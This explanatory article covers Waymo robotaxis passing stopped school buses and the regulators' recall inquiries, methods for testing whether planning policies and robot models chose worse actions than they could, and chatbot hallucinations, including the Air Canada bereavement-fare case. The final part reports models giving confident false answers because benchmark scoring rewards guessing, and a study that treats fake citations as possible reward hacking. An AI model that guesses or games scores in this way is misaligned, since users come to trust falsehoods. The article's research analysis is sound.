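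The arrangement between the car and the assistant looks like the most serious problem. Designers can build systems that tolerate faults like the assistant's wrong answer, but here one wrong word was enough to let the car go. The mistaken "No" sent the car past children who were boarding, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would only have made it wait briefly. The car should therefore have needed stronger evidence to move than to stay.

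Suppose the cars ask assistants about 1,000 buses with active signals each week, and the assistants wrongly answer "No" once in 200 times. Five cars a week would then drive past a bus. If two assistants had to agree before a car could move, and their mistakes were independent, a car would drive past a bus about once in 40 weeks. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because both assistants would see the same images, and a blurred or delayed image could mislead them both. Waymo could also program the cars to stay stopped while their own sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistants answer.

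NHTSA had already defined the system broadly enough to include remote assistance. In its letter of 3 December, it covered related systems "on or off the vehicle" and asked what criteria the software or the remote assistants used to decide that a car could proceed. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't describe what the assistant could see, and the board has yet to determine a probable cause. Koopman expected its final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about remote assistance across the industry.

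The January incident also shows why a correct repair may not end the failures. Waymo's update dealt with cars that drove on because the software wrongly calculated that they were in the way, but an assistant's wrong answer can also send a car past a stopped bus. There may be other causes too. The recall report describes only cars that were "stopped or stopping", but Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation doesn't match the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly stopped or even slowed. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that some cars didn't stop at all, while others treated the bus like an ordinary stop sign.

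### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall remedy is adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished updating the cars. NHTSA also wants to know what caused these later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and it was still open in NHTSA's listings on 19 November.

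Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). It also welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

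A majority of the incidents could have come after the update even if the update made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fleet had the update, and roughly 35 weeks of school followed before the query opened. If, for example, NHTSA's count covered both periods in full, with 36 incidents in the first and 70 in the second, about two thirds would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have halved from four to two. Closer scrutiny could also have brought more incidents to light. NHTSA keeps its total confidential, as Bot Mutiny points out, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

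The lack of citations that Waymo points to in its reply is good evidence in Austin, where every bus has a camera, but much weaker evidence in cities that rely on bystanders to report violations. It is also weaker because schools were closed for part of the time since March. Even if the violation rate had halved, Waymo's cars would still be breaking a law that the company had told the district a year earlier it had programmed them to obey.

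### Better than the average driver

Waymo's main defence was that its robotaxis were safer around school buses than human drivers. When the NTSB opened its investigation, the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that he was confident of this and that none of the incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

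The evidence on crashes in general favours Waymo. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, that counted only crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but that figure comes from a small sample.

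These results are weak evidence about how the robotaxis behave around school buses. The study ended before the August 2025 release, so it measured earlier software. A car can also pass many stopped buses without a crash, because usually no child is in its path. The relevant comparison is how often a driver fails to wait when meeting a bus with active signals. Two rough comparisons, one by Koopman and one in School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, used the number of vehicles instead.

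| | School Transportation News | Koopman |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo violations in Austin | 25 | 24 |
| Waymo cars | just over 100 | 200 |
| Violations per 100 Waymo cars | about 25 | 12 |
| Violations per 100 other vehicles | about 0.4 | about 1 |
| Waymo's rate compared with others | 65 times as high | about 12 times as high |

Both comparisons probably make Waymo look worse than it was, because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day, while a private car is usually parked. If a robotaxi spent six hours a day on the road while school buses were running, and a private car spent half an hour, the robotaxi would have 12 times as many chances to meet a bus. That would account for all of the difference in Koopman's comparison, but Waymo would still be about five times worse by the other estimate. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is necessary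 for a fair comparison. An equivalent figure for human drivers is harder to get, because the citations record only those who failed to stop.

School Transportation News cites an estimate that drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses 43.5 million times a year, extrapolated from a one-day count by bus drivers. In Austin, a school police official said that about 98% of people cited in the first semester didn't receive a second citation. Waymo's record is worse than that if the software shared by its cars counts as one driver with 24 violations, but most of those violations could have been first offences if each car counts as a separate driver. Treating the software as the driver seems more accurate, because a citation for one car changes nothing until engineers update the software, and an update then changes every car.

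Koopman rejects the comparison with the average. A person who passes a school bus can't escape the fine by pointing to a good driving record, and Koopman sees no reason to treat a company differently. He argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as "a careful and competent human driver" in each specific situation. A reader of his second article replied that some worse behaviour in rare situations may be acceptable if automated cars save many lives overall, especially since most people commit several traffic violations a day.

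A lower crash rate can justify letting robotaxis operate, but it doesn't show that passing a stopped school bus was acceptable. Each violation still counts as a failure that needs correcting. Waymo's response was consistent with this view, since its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

Koopman wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from buses that were loading or unloading until a correction worked. Waymo took similar precautions in two later recalls. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes the first, in which the company found that its cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps for 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent remedy (recall 26E026). In the second, cars could enter closed construction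 zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles (recall 26E035).

Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend service during the hours when children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused. The suspension would have stopped service for more than eight hours of every school day, and some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often than Waymo's cars according to IIHS figures. Koopman points out that school districts publish the locations and approximate times of their bus stops, so Waymo could have routed its cars around them instead of suspending service.

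## Planning systems that choose worse actions than they could

A *planning system* is a program that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal. Testers can check some of its choices against a rule, such as the traffic law that requires a car to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. But no law sets the order in which a warehouse robot should collect its packages, so to call the robot's choice a failure, testers have to show that a better one was available. This is often harder than noticing that something went wrong.

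Researchers often explain planning with a robot on a small grid. In this example, the robot starts at A2 and has to reach D2. It can move up, down, left or right, one square at a time, and is destroyed if it enters a square with lava.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | |
| 2 | robot | lava | lava | goal |
| 3 | | | | |

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the robot and the lava. An *action* is a move that changes one state into another. The *goal* is for the robot to stand on D2. An *action policy* is the rule that picks the next action in each state. A person could write out this rule for twelve squares, but for larger problems developers often train a neural network to pick the actions.

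Suppose a trained policy sends the robot up to A1, along the top row to D1 and down to the goal. That takes five moves, and no safe route is shorter.

### Failures that no policy could avoid

Now suppose lava fills all of column B. The robot can't leave column A, so it will miss the goal whatever policy it follows. Many tests would still record a failure. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual oracle as a function that checks the record of a run for unwanted behaviour, such as a broken safety rule. Such an oracle can detect a crash but can't determine whether the policy could have avoided it.

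Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, proposed a definition that takes the alternatives into account. Let cost(π, s) be the total cost of the actions that policy π takes from state s, or infinity if it never reaches the goal. Let best(s) be the lowest cost that any policy could achieve from s. The state s is a *bug* in π if

cost(π, s) > best(s)

If each move costs 1, the policy's cost and the lowest possible cost from the starting state in the first grid are both 5, so that state is not a bug. If lava fills column B, both costs are infinite, so the starting state is still not a bug. From B3 in the first grid, just below the lava, the best route goes through C3 and D3 and takes three moves. If the policy sends the robot back through column A and over the top, it takes seven, so this state is a bug with a gap of four moves.

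A tester who cares only about reaching the goal can ignore the number of moves, and then B3 is no longer a bug. Testing can also use a different objective from training. Developers may train a car's policy to save time and avoid crashes, but test it only for avoidable crashes, because those matter most.

A state can be a bug even if the policy's next move looks sensible. In a corridor of four squares with a goal at each end, a robot's policy might move right from the second square and left from the third. Either move could be part of a route to a goal, but together they send the robot back and forth forever. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore judge the whole run that follows from a state, though their test doesn't identify which decision caused the problem.

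### Looking for a better plan

To find best(s), a tester has to solve the planning problem perfectly. That is easy on the grid, but ten packages that can each be in any of 100 places have 10²⁰ possible arrangements. A computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. Planning programs skip most arrangements, but many problems are still too large for them to solve perfectly. Learned policies are most useful for those problems.

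To confirm a bug, a tester only needs a plan that is better than the policy's, even if it isn't the best possible. For example, any five-move route from B3 proves that the policy's seven-move route is a bug. A lower limit on the number of moves can't confirm a bug. The straight line from A2 to D2 is three moves long and the policy takes five, but the lava makes five the minimum. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that this holds in general. A tester with only upper and lower limits on the best cost can confirm a bug only by finding something better than the policy, and applying the same limits to a second state adds nothing.

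Several test oracles search for a better plan using little computation. One, called Lookahead, tries every pair of opening moves and then lets the policy take over. From B3, one such pair takes the robot to D3, and if the policy then moves up to the goal, Lookahead has found the three-move route. Another oracle uses Aras, an existing tool that tries to improve the policy's own plan. If the robot can undo the effects of every action, a missed goal can be judged avoidable without any search, because the robot could always have gone back to a state from which the goal was reachable.

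Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural network policies on ten standard planning problems. They used only puzzles that the policy could solve from the normal start, and generated up to 200 test states for each by taking random moves. The table gives percentages for five of the problems. They were able to build a perfect check for whether a goal was reachable, and used it to get the figures for avoidable failures.

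| Problem | Failures that were avoidable | Failures that Lookahead confirmed as bugs | Successes for which an oracle found a cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100 | 65.3 | 56.5 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 1.1 | 0.5 | 60.0 |
| Floortile | 4.6 | 0.7 | 49.0 |
| Spanner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gripper | no failures | no failures | 90.2 |

In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the policy could have avoided every failure. Matching Blocksworld has dead ends, and only about one failure in a hundred was avoidable. Counting only missed goals would have made both policies look bad. In Gripper, the policy reached the goal from every test state, so its only faults were in plan cost. The oracles found a lower-cost plan for nine states in ten. Since the definition counts any gap, however small, a developer would probably want to set a minimum before treating all of these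 as bugs.

The number of bugs found also depends on how hard the tester searches for better actions, so a low count may mean only that the tester was weak. *Learning from the Test* (2026) describes a method that trains challenger agents to expose cases where a system behaves worse than it could. In MountainCar, a game about driving an underpowered car up a hill, challengers trained by one method exposed an average of 3,752 bugs, while those trained by another exposed 1,243.

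### Making the task easier

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to recognise some avoidable failures without planning. It uses a metamorphic relation between two states, one easier than the other. If the policy succeeds in the harder state but fails in the easier one, it has a bug.

On the grid, a tester can make the task easier by removing the lava from B2, which leaves every old route open. Suppose the policy now moves right to B2 and then right again into the lava at C2, perhaps because a clear square beside the robot always meant a clear row in training. The same policy reached the goal in five moves on the original grid, so a safe route of at most five moves must still exist, and the failure was avoidable.

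Enişer's doctoral thesis, *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (2025), reports tests on three games. In Highway, a car weaves through traffic, and removing a car ahead makes the task easier. In LunarLander, lowering the ground gives a spacecraft more time to land, and in BipedalWalker, smoother ground makes walking easier for a two-legged robot. The oracle runs the policy on a test state and then on up to 500 slightly harder versions of it. If the policy does better on any harder version, the oracle reports the test state as a bug.

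The game Highway was small enough for Enişer to compute which of the policy's failures were avoidable. In that game, the relaxation oracle reported 632 bugs on average, compared with 650 for a perfect oracle. In the other two games, at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable.

A policy can choose the best available action and still fail by chance, so Enişer ran the policy 30 times on each state and compared failure rates. Thirty runs is a small sample when the oracle can choose among 500 harder versions of a state. Suppose the policy fails in three of its 30 runs, and none of those failures was avoidable. If the harder versions are only slightly harder, at least one of them is likely to show two failures or fewer by chance, and the oracle would wrongly report a bug. The close match in Highway makes it unlikely that false alarms dominated there, but the totals alone can't rule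 them out.

A faster version of the oracle fixes the random events in advance and compares single runs. It took 0.6 seconds per state in LunarLander instead of 10. It can report a bug when a policy made a sensible choice that turned out badly, but 99% of the bugs it reported in LunarLander also showed up as a difference in failure rates.

*Gimitest* (2026) applies the same method to Cart Pole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, and reports over 100 cases in which a policy kept the pole up from one starting angle but dropped it from an easier one. Eniser and colleagues designed their relaxations by hand, but *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (2023) shows how to derive them automatically for planning problems. Its technique looks for pairs of states in which the second can match every move available in the first.

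Relaxation can't expose a policy that fails in both states, so it would miss the fault if the robot also walked into the lava in the original grid. The tester must also be right that the second state is easier. In Highway, the other cars keep their lane and speed, so removing one can't make another more dangerous. If the other drivers reacted to each other, removing a slow car might let a faster one catch up with the car under test.

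### A planner beside the agent

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that searches for a safe plan to determine why an agent failed. AIProbe creates varied tasks in a simulator, for example by changing the size of a grid and the positions of lava. It gives each task to the agent and to a separate search planner, which has the same actions available but does not use the agent's model of the world. If the planner, by trying out series of actions in the simulator, finds a safe plan for a task that the agent failed, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If no safe plan exists, it attributes the failure to the environment.

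When the grid has lava only at C2, the planner would find a five-move route, so the agent that burned up was at fault. When lava fills column B, the planner would try A1, A2 and A3, find no way out, and report the task as impossible.

Mehta and colleagues ran 10,000 tasks of this kind. On average, 6,815 were impossible, and the agent solved all the others. A tester without the planner would have recorded a 68% failure rate for an agent that made no mistakes. When the researchers removed the information about lava from the agent's picture of the world, the agent also failed 2,138 of the 3,185 possible tasks.

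The results for aircraft collision avoidance are harder to interpret. Agents with deliberately damaged models made 96 to 125 errors, compared with 263 for the normal agent, apparently because they flew faster and so got away from the other aircraft. However, the paper's tables give totals for the normal agent's failures that range from 54 to 483. If the lowest total is right, the damaged agents did worse than the normal one.

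AIProbe's two verdicts also differ in strength. A plan that works proves that the task was possible, but a search that finds no plan may have missed one. In Flappy Bird, a game about steering a bird between pipes, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, it classified 817 others as impossible, whereas a plain search that tries every short plan before any longer one could establish this for only 20. AIProbe is supposed to confirm such verdicts with a plain search, so given this gap, some failures that it attributed to the environment may have been the agent's.

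The planner also works only if each action has the same effect every time. Mehta and colleagues could not use it on BipedalWalker because small rounding errors in the physics software make runs differ, so they could not tell how many of the roughly 7,900 failures AIProbe recorded there were avoidable. Enişer had treated the same game as deterministic.

A planner that can test moves in a simulator has an advantage over the agent, because it can discover a hazard, back up and try again. Mehta and colleagues describe an agent that had no information about lava, so it could not have known which squares were dangerous. They reasonably call this failure an agent error, since the designers left out information the agent needed. But if fog had hidden the lava from a well-designed robot, it would be unfair to blame the robot for missing a safe route, even though one existed. A fair test should compare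 the agent with the best policy that has the same information.

### Checking a robot step by step

The most advanced robots now use *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually test these models in a simulator by checking the final state. If the instruction was to put a bowl in a drawer and close it, the test checks that the bowl is inside and the drawer is shut. This check can't detect a bad action in a run that ends correctly, and when a run fails, it doesn't show where the failure occurred.

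In *MANGO*, Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes more detailed oracles. For an instruction to store a bottle in a fridge, the oracle would check that the robot opened the fridge and picked up the bottle, in either order, then put the bottle inside and closed the door. One AI model proposes the steps and a check for each, using the simulator's functions, such as one that tests whether one object is inside another. Other models look for mistakes, and one more decides whether to accept the result or send it back.

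Valle and colleagues tested MANGO on 34 household tasks from two collections, LIBERO_10 and RoboCasa. They generated oracles for each task ten times, and 303 of the 340 ran in the simulator. In 2,814 runs using only those 303, the step-by-step oracles agreed with the hand-written end-state checks 91% of the time.

The researchers inspected all 263 disagreements. In 85 of them, MANGO had filled in a simulator function incorrectly and reported a false failure. In others, the end-state check had missed a problem. In one run, a robot left a bottle outside a cabinet, and the closing door pushed it in by chance. The end-state check passed the run, but MANGO's oracle failed it because the robot had never put the bottle inside. An owner who only wants the bottle stored might accept this result, but closing the door on a bottle could also break it.

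Other disagreements, in 48 runs of a single task, arose because objects bounced out of a container after the robot had placed them there. MANGO's oracle passed these runs because the robot had completed the step. Valle and colleagues defend that verdict, arguing that the bounce was a flaw in the simulated physics. But the oracle would also pass a real robot that dropped objects in so hard that they bounced out. It checks that each step happened, and would need an extra rule to check that the result lasted.

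MANGO was less reliable at locating the first step that went wrong. Valle and colleagues watched videos of 336 runs that both kinds of oracle had marked as failed, and MANGO had identified the right step in 78% of them. It was right every time on LIBERO_10 but only 70% of the time on RoboCasa, where objects sometimes stick to the robot's hand and the simulator gives incomplete information about grasping.

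The overall figure was 50% before the researchers corrected two simulator functions. One measured height from the floor, so it counted objects resting on a table as lifted. The other miscalculated the distance between an object and the robot's hand. The researchers found both faults by examining MANGO's mistakes on the same tasks, so a developer who uses MANGO with a new simulator may start closer to 50%.

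Correctly identifying the step that failed doesn't show that the robot chose badly. If the bottle was out of reach, MANGO could correctly report that the grasp failed, even though no policy could have succeeded. A search planner could in principle check whether success was possible, but Valle and colleagues found that replays of the same recorded run sometimes ended differently. The same problem caused AIProbe's planner to fail on BipedalWalker.

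## Chatbots that state falsehoods

A chatbot's answers about a company's rules should be easier to check than a robot's choice of route, because the company has usually published its rules, while nobody has written down the best route. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, deals with a chatbot that misstated such a rule.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot replied that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that a customer who had already travelled could claim one by sending in a form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the journey.

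Moffatt bought two flights for about $1,640 and applied for the lower fare on 17 November, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and pointed out the link.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a chatbot is part of the website and that the airline is "responsible for all the information on its website". It also saw no reason why customers should trust one part of the site more than another, or check them against each other. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

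Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It may have been a language model, or an older program that picked from replies written by staff. Classifying the failure or preventing the next one requires knowing which it was, though the tribunal didn't need to know because the customer lost the same money either way.

### What counts as a hallucination

A *hallucination* is false or unsupported content that a language model presents as fact. Researchers disagree about the details of this definition, and the Air Canada reply shows why.

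Some researchers count any plausible statement that is false about the world as a hallucination. The 90-day rule that Air Canada's chatbot stated would qualify, because the airline did not accept late claims.

Others ask whether the output contradicts a source given to the model, such as a document or the user's own question. If Air Canada had given a language model its bereavement page, the reply contradicted that page and was a hallucination in this sense too. If the airline had instead supplied an outdated page containing the 90-day rule, the model would have repeated its source faithfully, and the customer would still have received false information because the document was wrong.

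A stricter definition also covers statements that no source supports, even if they are true. For example, it would apply if the chatbot had added that most refunds arrive within three weeks and nothing in its training data or the supplied pages supported this.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood. They call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the user's prompt and *extrinsic* if it contradicts the training data or outside reality. In one of their intrinsic examples, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, when the correct answer is 1. Other researchers might call that a counting mistake and leave it out of their hallucination totals.

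A benchmark's results depend on how its designers define hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) asks what a developer has measured when a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", and whether the improvement would carry over to another setting. It might not, because training a model to stick closely to supplied documents should improve its score on a test of summaries but could make its statements about the world less accurate if the documents are out of date.

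The paper proposes to treat every hallucination as a mistaken picture of some reference world, which benchmark designers would have to specify. That world could be the source document for a summary, or the current refund policy for an airline's chatbot. The paper also suggests building tests from games and simulated databases, where the designers know every fact and a program can label the answers. However, a model that does well with a consistent simulated database may still do badly with a real company's contradictory web pages.

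The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) formally defines a hallucination as a response outside a set of acceptable ones. It acknowledges that this definition would count a correct answer as a hallucination if its wording differed from every answer in the set, and that recognising equivalent meanings takes a more sophisticated measure.

### Why training produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements arise naturally in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They compare writing with an easier task, which is to tell valid statements from errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The test for the easier task takes half its examples from each. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and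 colleagues prove that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text at that threshold. Pretraining tends to make it small.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model with no other information gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365, though only one is right and 364 are wrong. The test labels every date "error" because 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364. The test therefore misclassifies all the valid examples, which make up half the total. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or about 99.7%, which matches the error rate of picking a date at random (364/365).

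The same reasoning gives an estimate for facts that are rare in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in a large training set appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training data contains no errors, and whether or not the model produces text one word at a time.

Invented references fit this theory less well, because they have been a prominent kind of hallucination even though authors publicise their work and its title usually appears in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. The rate of false references also seems to depend on the subject. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were false on scientific topics with a broad consensus.

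### How scoring rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for *abstention* (declining to answer instead of guessing). The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contained false statements.

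Plain scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's answer has a 20% chance of being right, answering earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Guessing would score higher on average even if the chance were one in a thousand.

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

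p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The guess with a 20% chance is now worth an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so the model should abstain. When p is exactly 0.75, answering earns an average of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, the same as abstaining. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

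OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The other rows show what each model would score per 100 questions under different penalties for wrong answers.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
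| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead of the other model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer reverses the order. But with a one-point penalty, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero and beat both models, so the penalty has to suit the purpose of the test.

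The two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess, so the comparison can't show that scoring caused the difference. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the research published in *Nature*, reports a better experiment. The researchers first gave SimpleQA to GPT-5-mini without mentioning the scoring. It answered 16.0% of the questions correctly, got 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. When they told it that abstaining would earn nothing and that it should always make its best guess, it left 1.5% unanswered and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions.

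The model had therefore been holding back answers it could have given. If its other answers stayed the same, it guessed on about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about six of them right, a success rate of less than 10%, compared with 43% on the questions it had chosen to answer. Its abstentions were mostly sensible, but plain scoring would have penalised them.

### Objections to penalising errors

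Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that people would abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. The article calls this figure conservative, based on what OpenAI's paper reports about uncertain facts in training data. But the paper's 20% figure was an illustration about birthdays, and most questions people ask a chatbot are not about facts that appear only once in the training data. Developers could also set a lower confidence threshold for casual use and a higher one for medicine. The article's objection about cost is harder to answer, because a system that produces several answers to estimate its confidence needs several times as much computing. That may be worth paying for in financial trading but not in a free chatbot.

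Another objection is that hallucination is unavoidable, which limits what better scoring can achieve. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and co-authors that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would be of limited use but would never state a falsehood. The two claims may be compatible, because the proof defines hallucination as a mismatch with the correct answer, which presumably includes "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues count that response as valid.

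Models may also state falsehoods for reasons that have little to do with benchmarks. The same 2026 paper points out that developers train models on human ratings and that raters prefer responses that agree with them. A penalty on factual tests would not remove the incentive to agree. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but don't separate them experimentally. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, so any difference in its behaviour would have to come from something other than knowledge.

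A penalty that works in a test may also backfire in training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) accepts that a perfectly rational test-taker would respond to the penalty as intended. But training changes a model in small steps, based on the answers it happens to produce. The paper finds that this process can have the opposite result, and that the usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, doesn't reliably prevent it. Such training could get stuck, because a model that has learned to abstain almost every time produces hardly any correct answers for the training to reward.

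However, abstention training does not always go wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave the model Qwen3-8B one point for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. Although the model could have earned the maximum score by never answering, after training it abstained on 55.2% of questions in the PopQA set and 27.5% in the GPQA set, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% of its earlier level. The paper reports that it abstained mainly when it was uncertain.

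Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer does not always make it cautious enough. The *Nature* paper tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with the scoring stated in each question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but when a wrong answer cost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below the zero they would have received for refusing every question. The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. Their three categories also do not cover hedged answers such as "probably in the autumn".

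### Checking claims against sources

A company can't write an answer key like SimpleQA's for every question its customers might ask. The most direct way to check answers without a key is to compare them with documents. A detector splits an answer into separate claims and searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to each one. A language model then classifies the passages as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.

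The Air Canada reply mainly claims that the airline offers reduced bereavement fares and that a customer can apply for them after travelling. The airline's bereavement page would support the first claim but contradict the second, so a detector with access to that page could have blocked the reply before Moffatt saw it.

This method fails when the documents are wrong. If the search had returned an old page with the 90-day rule, the detector would have approved the reply. The search can also return a passage about a different fare, or find nothing, which can lead the detector to flag a true statement as unsupported. The method also misses misleading omissions. If a chatbot describes a discount correctly but leaves out the deadline, the documents support every claim it made. The model that compares claims with passages also makes mistakes, as any model judge does.

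Searching for relevant documents and giving them to the chatbot before it answers also helps, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Search also would not help much with tasks such as counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

### Semantic entropy

Other detectors need no documents. They ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. A model that has no basis for an answer often gives a different one each time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this *confabulation*. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in the autumn, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

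Wording varies even when the meaning doesn't, so a simple comparison of texts would raise too many false alarms. *Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors described in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can check. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, a simple version of the measure is

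H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot ten times where a little-known chemist studied. Two answers are "Paris", two are "She studied in Paris", two are "In the French capital", three are "Lyon" and one is "Geneva". Grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 1.30 bits. Counting the three wordings of Paris as different answers would raise it to 2.25 bits. With ten answers, the entropy can range from 0 bits, when all have the same meaning, to 3.32 bits, when all have different meanings. The tester picks a limit, perhaps 1 bit, and the system abstains or warns the user when the entropy is above it.

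Some questions have many right answers. A model asked to name a French chemist may give ten different names, all correct, and the high entropy would be a false alarm.

The most serious weakness of entropy as a detector is that it misses errors the model repeats. If a false statement is common in the training text, the model may give it ten times out of ten, and the entropy is 0. The letter-count error is nearly as hard to detect. DeepSeek-V3 always answered 2 or 3, never the correct 1, so its answers formed at most two groups and the entropy could not exceed 1 bit. If Air Canada's chatbot gave every customer the same 90-day rule, asking it again would not have exposed the error.

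The *Nature* paper's results give an idea of how common repeated errors are. In the paper's simpler check, a model answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The table shows percentages of all 4,326 questions. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Correct, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check |
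|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
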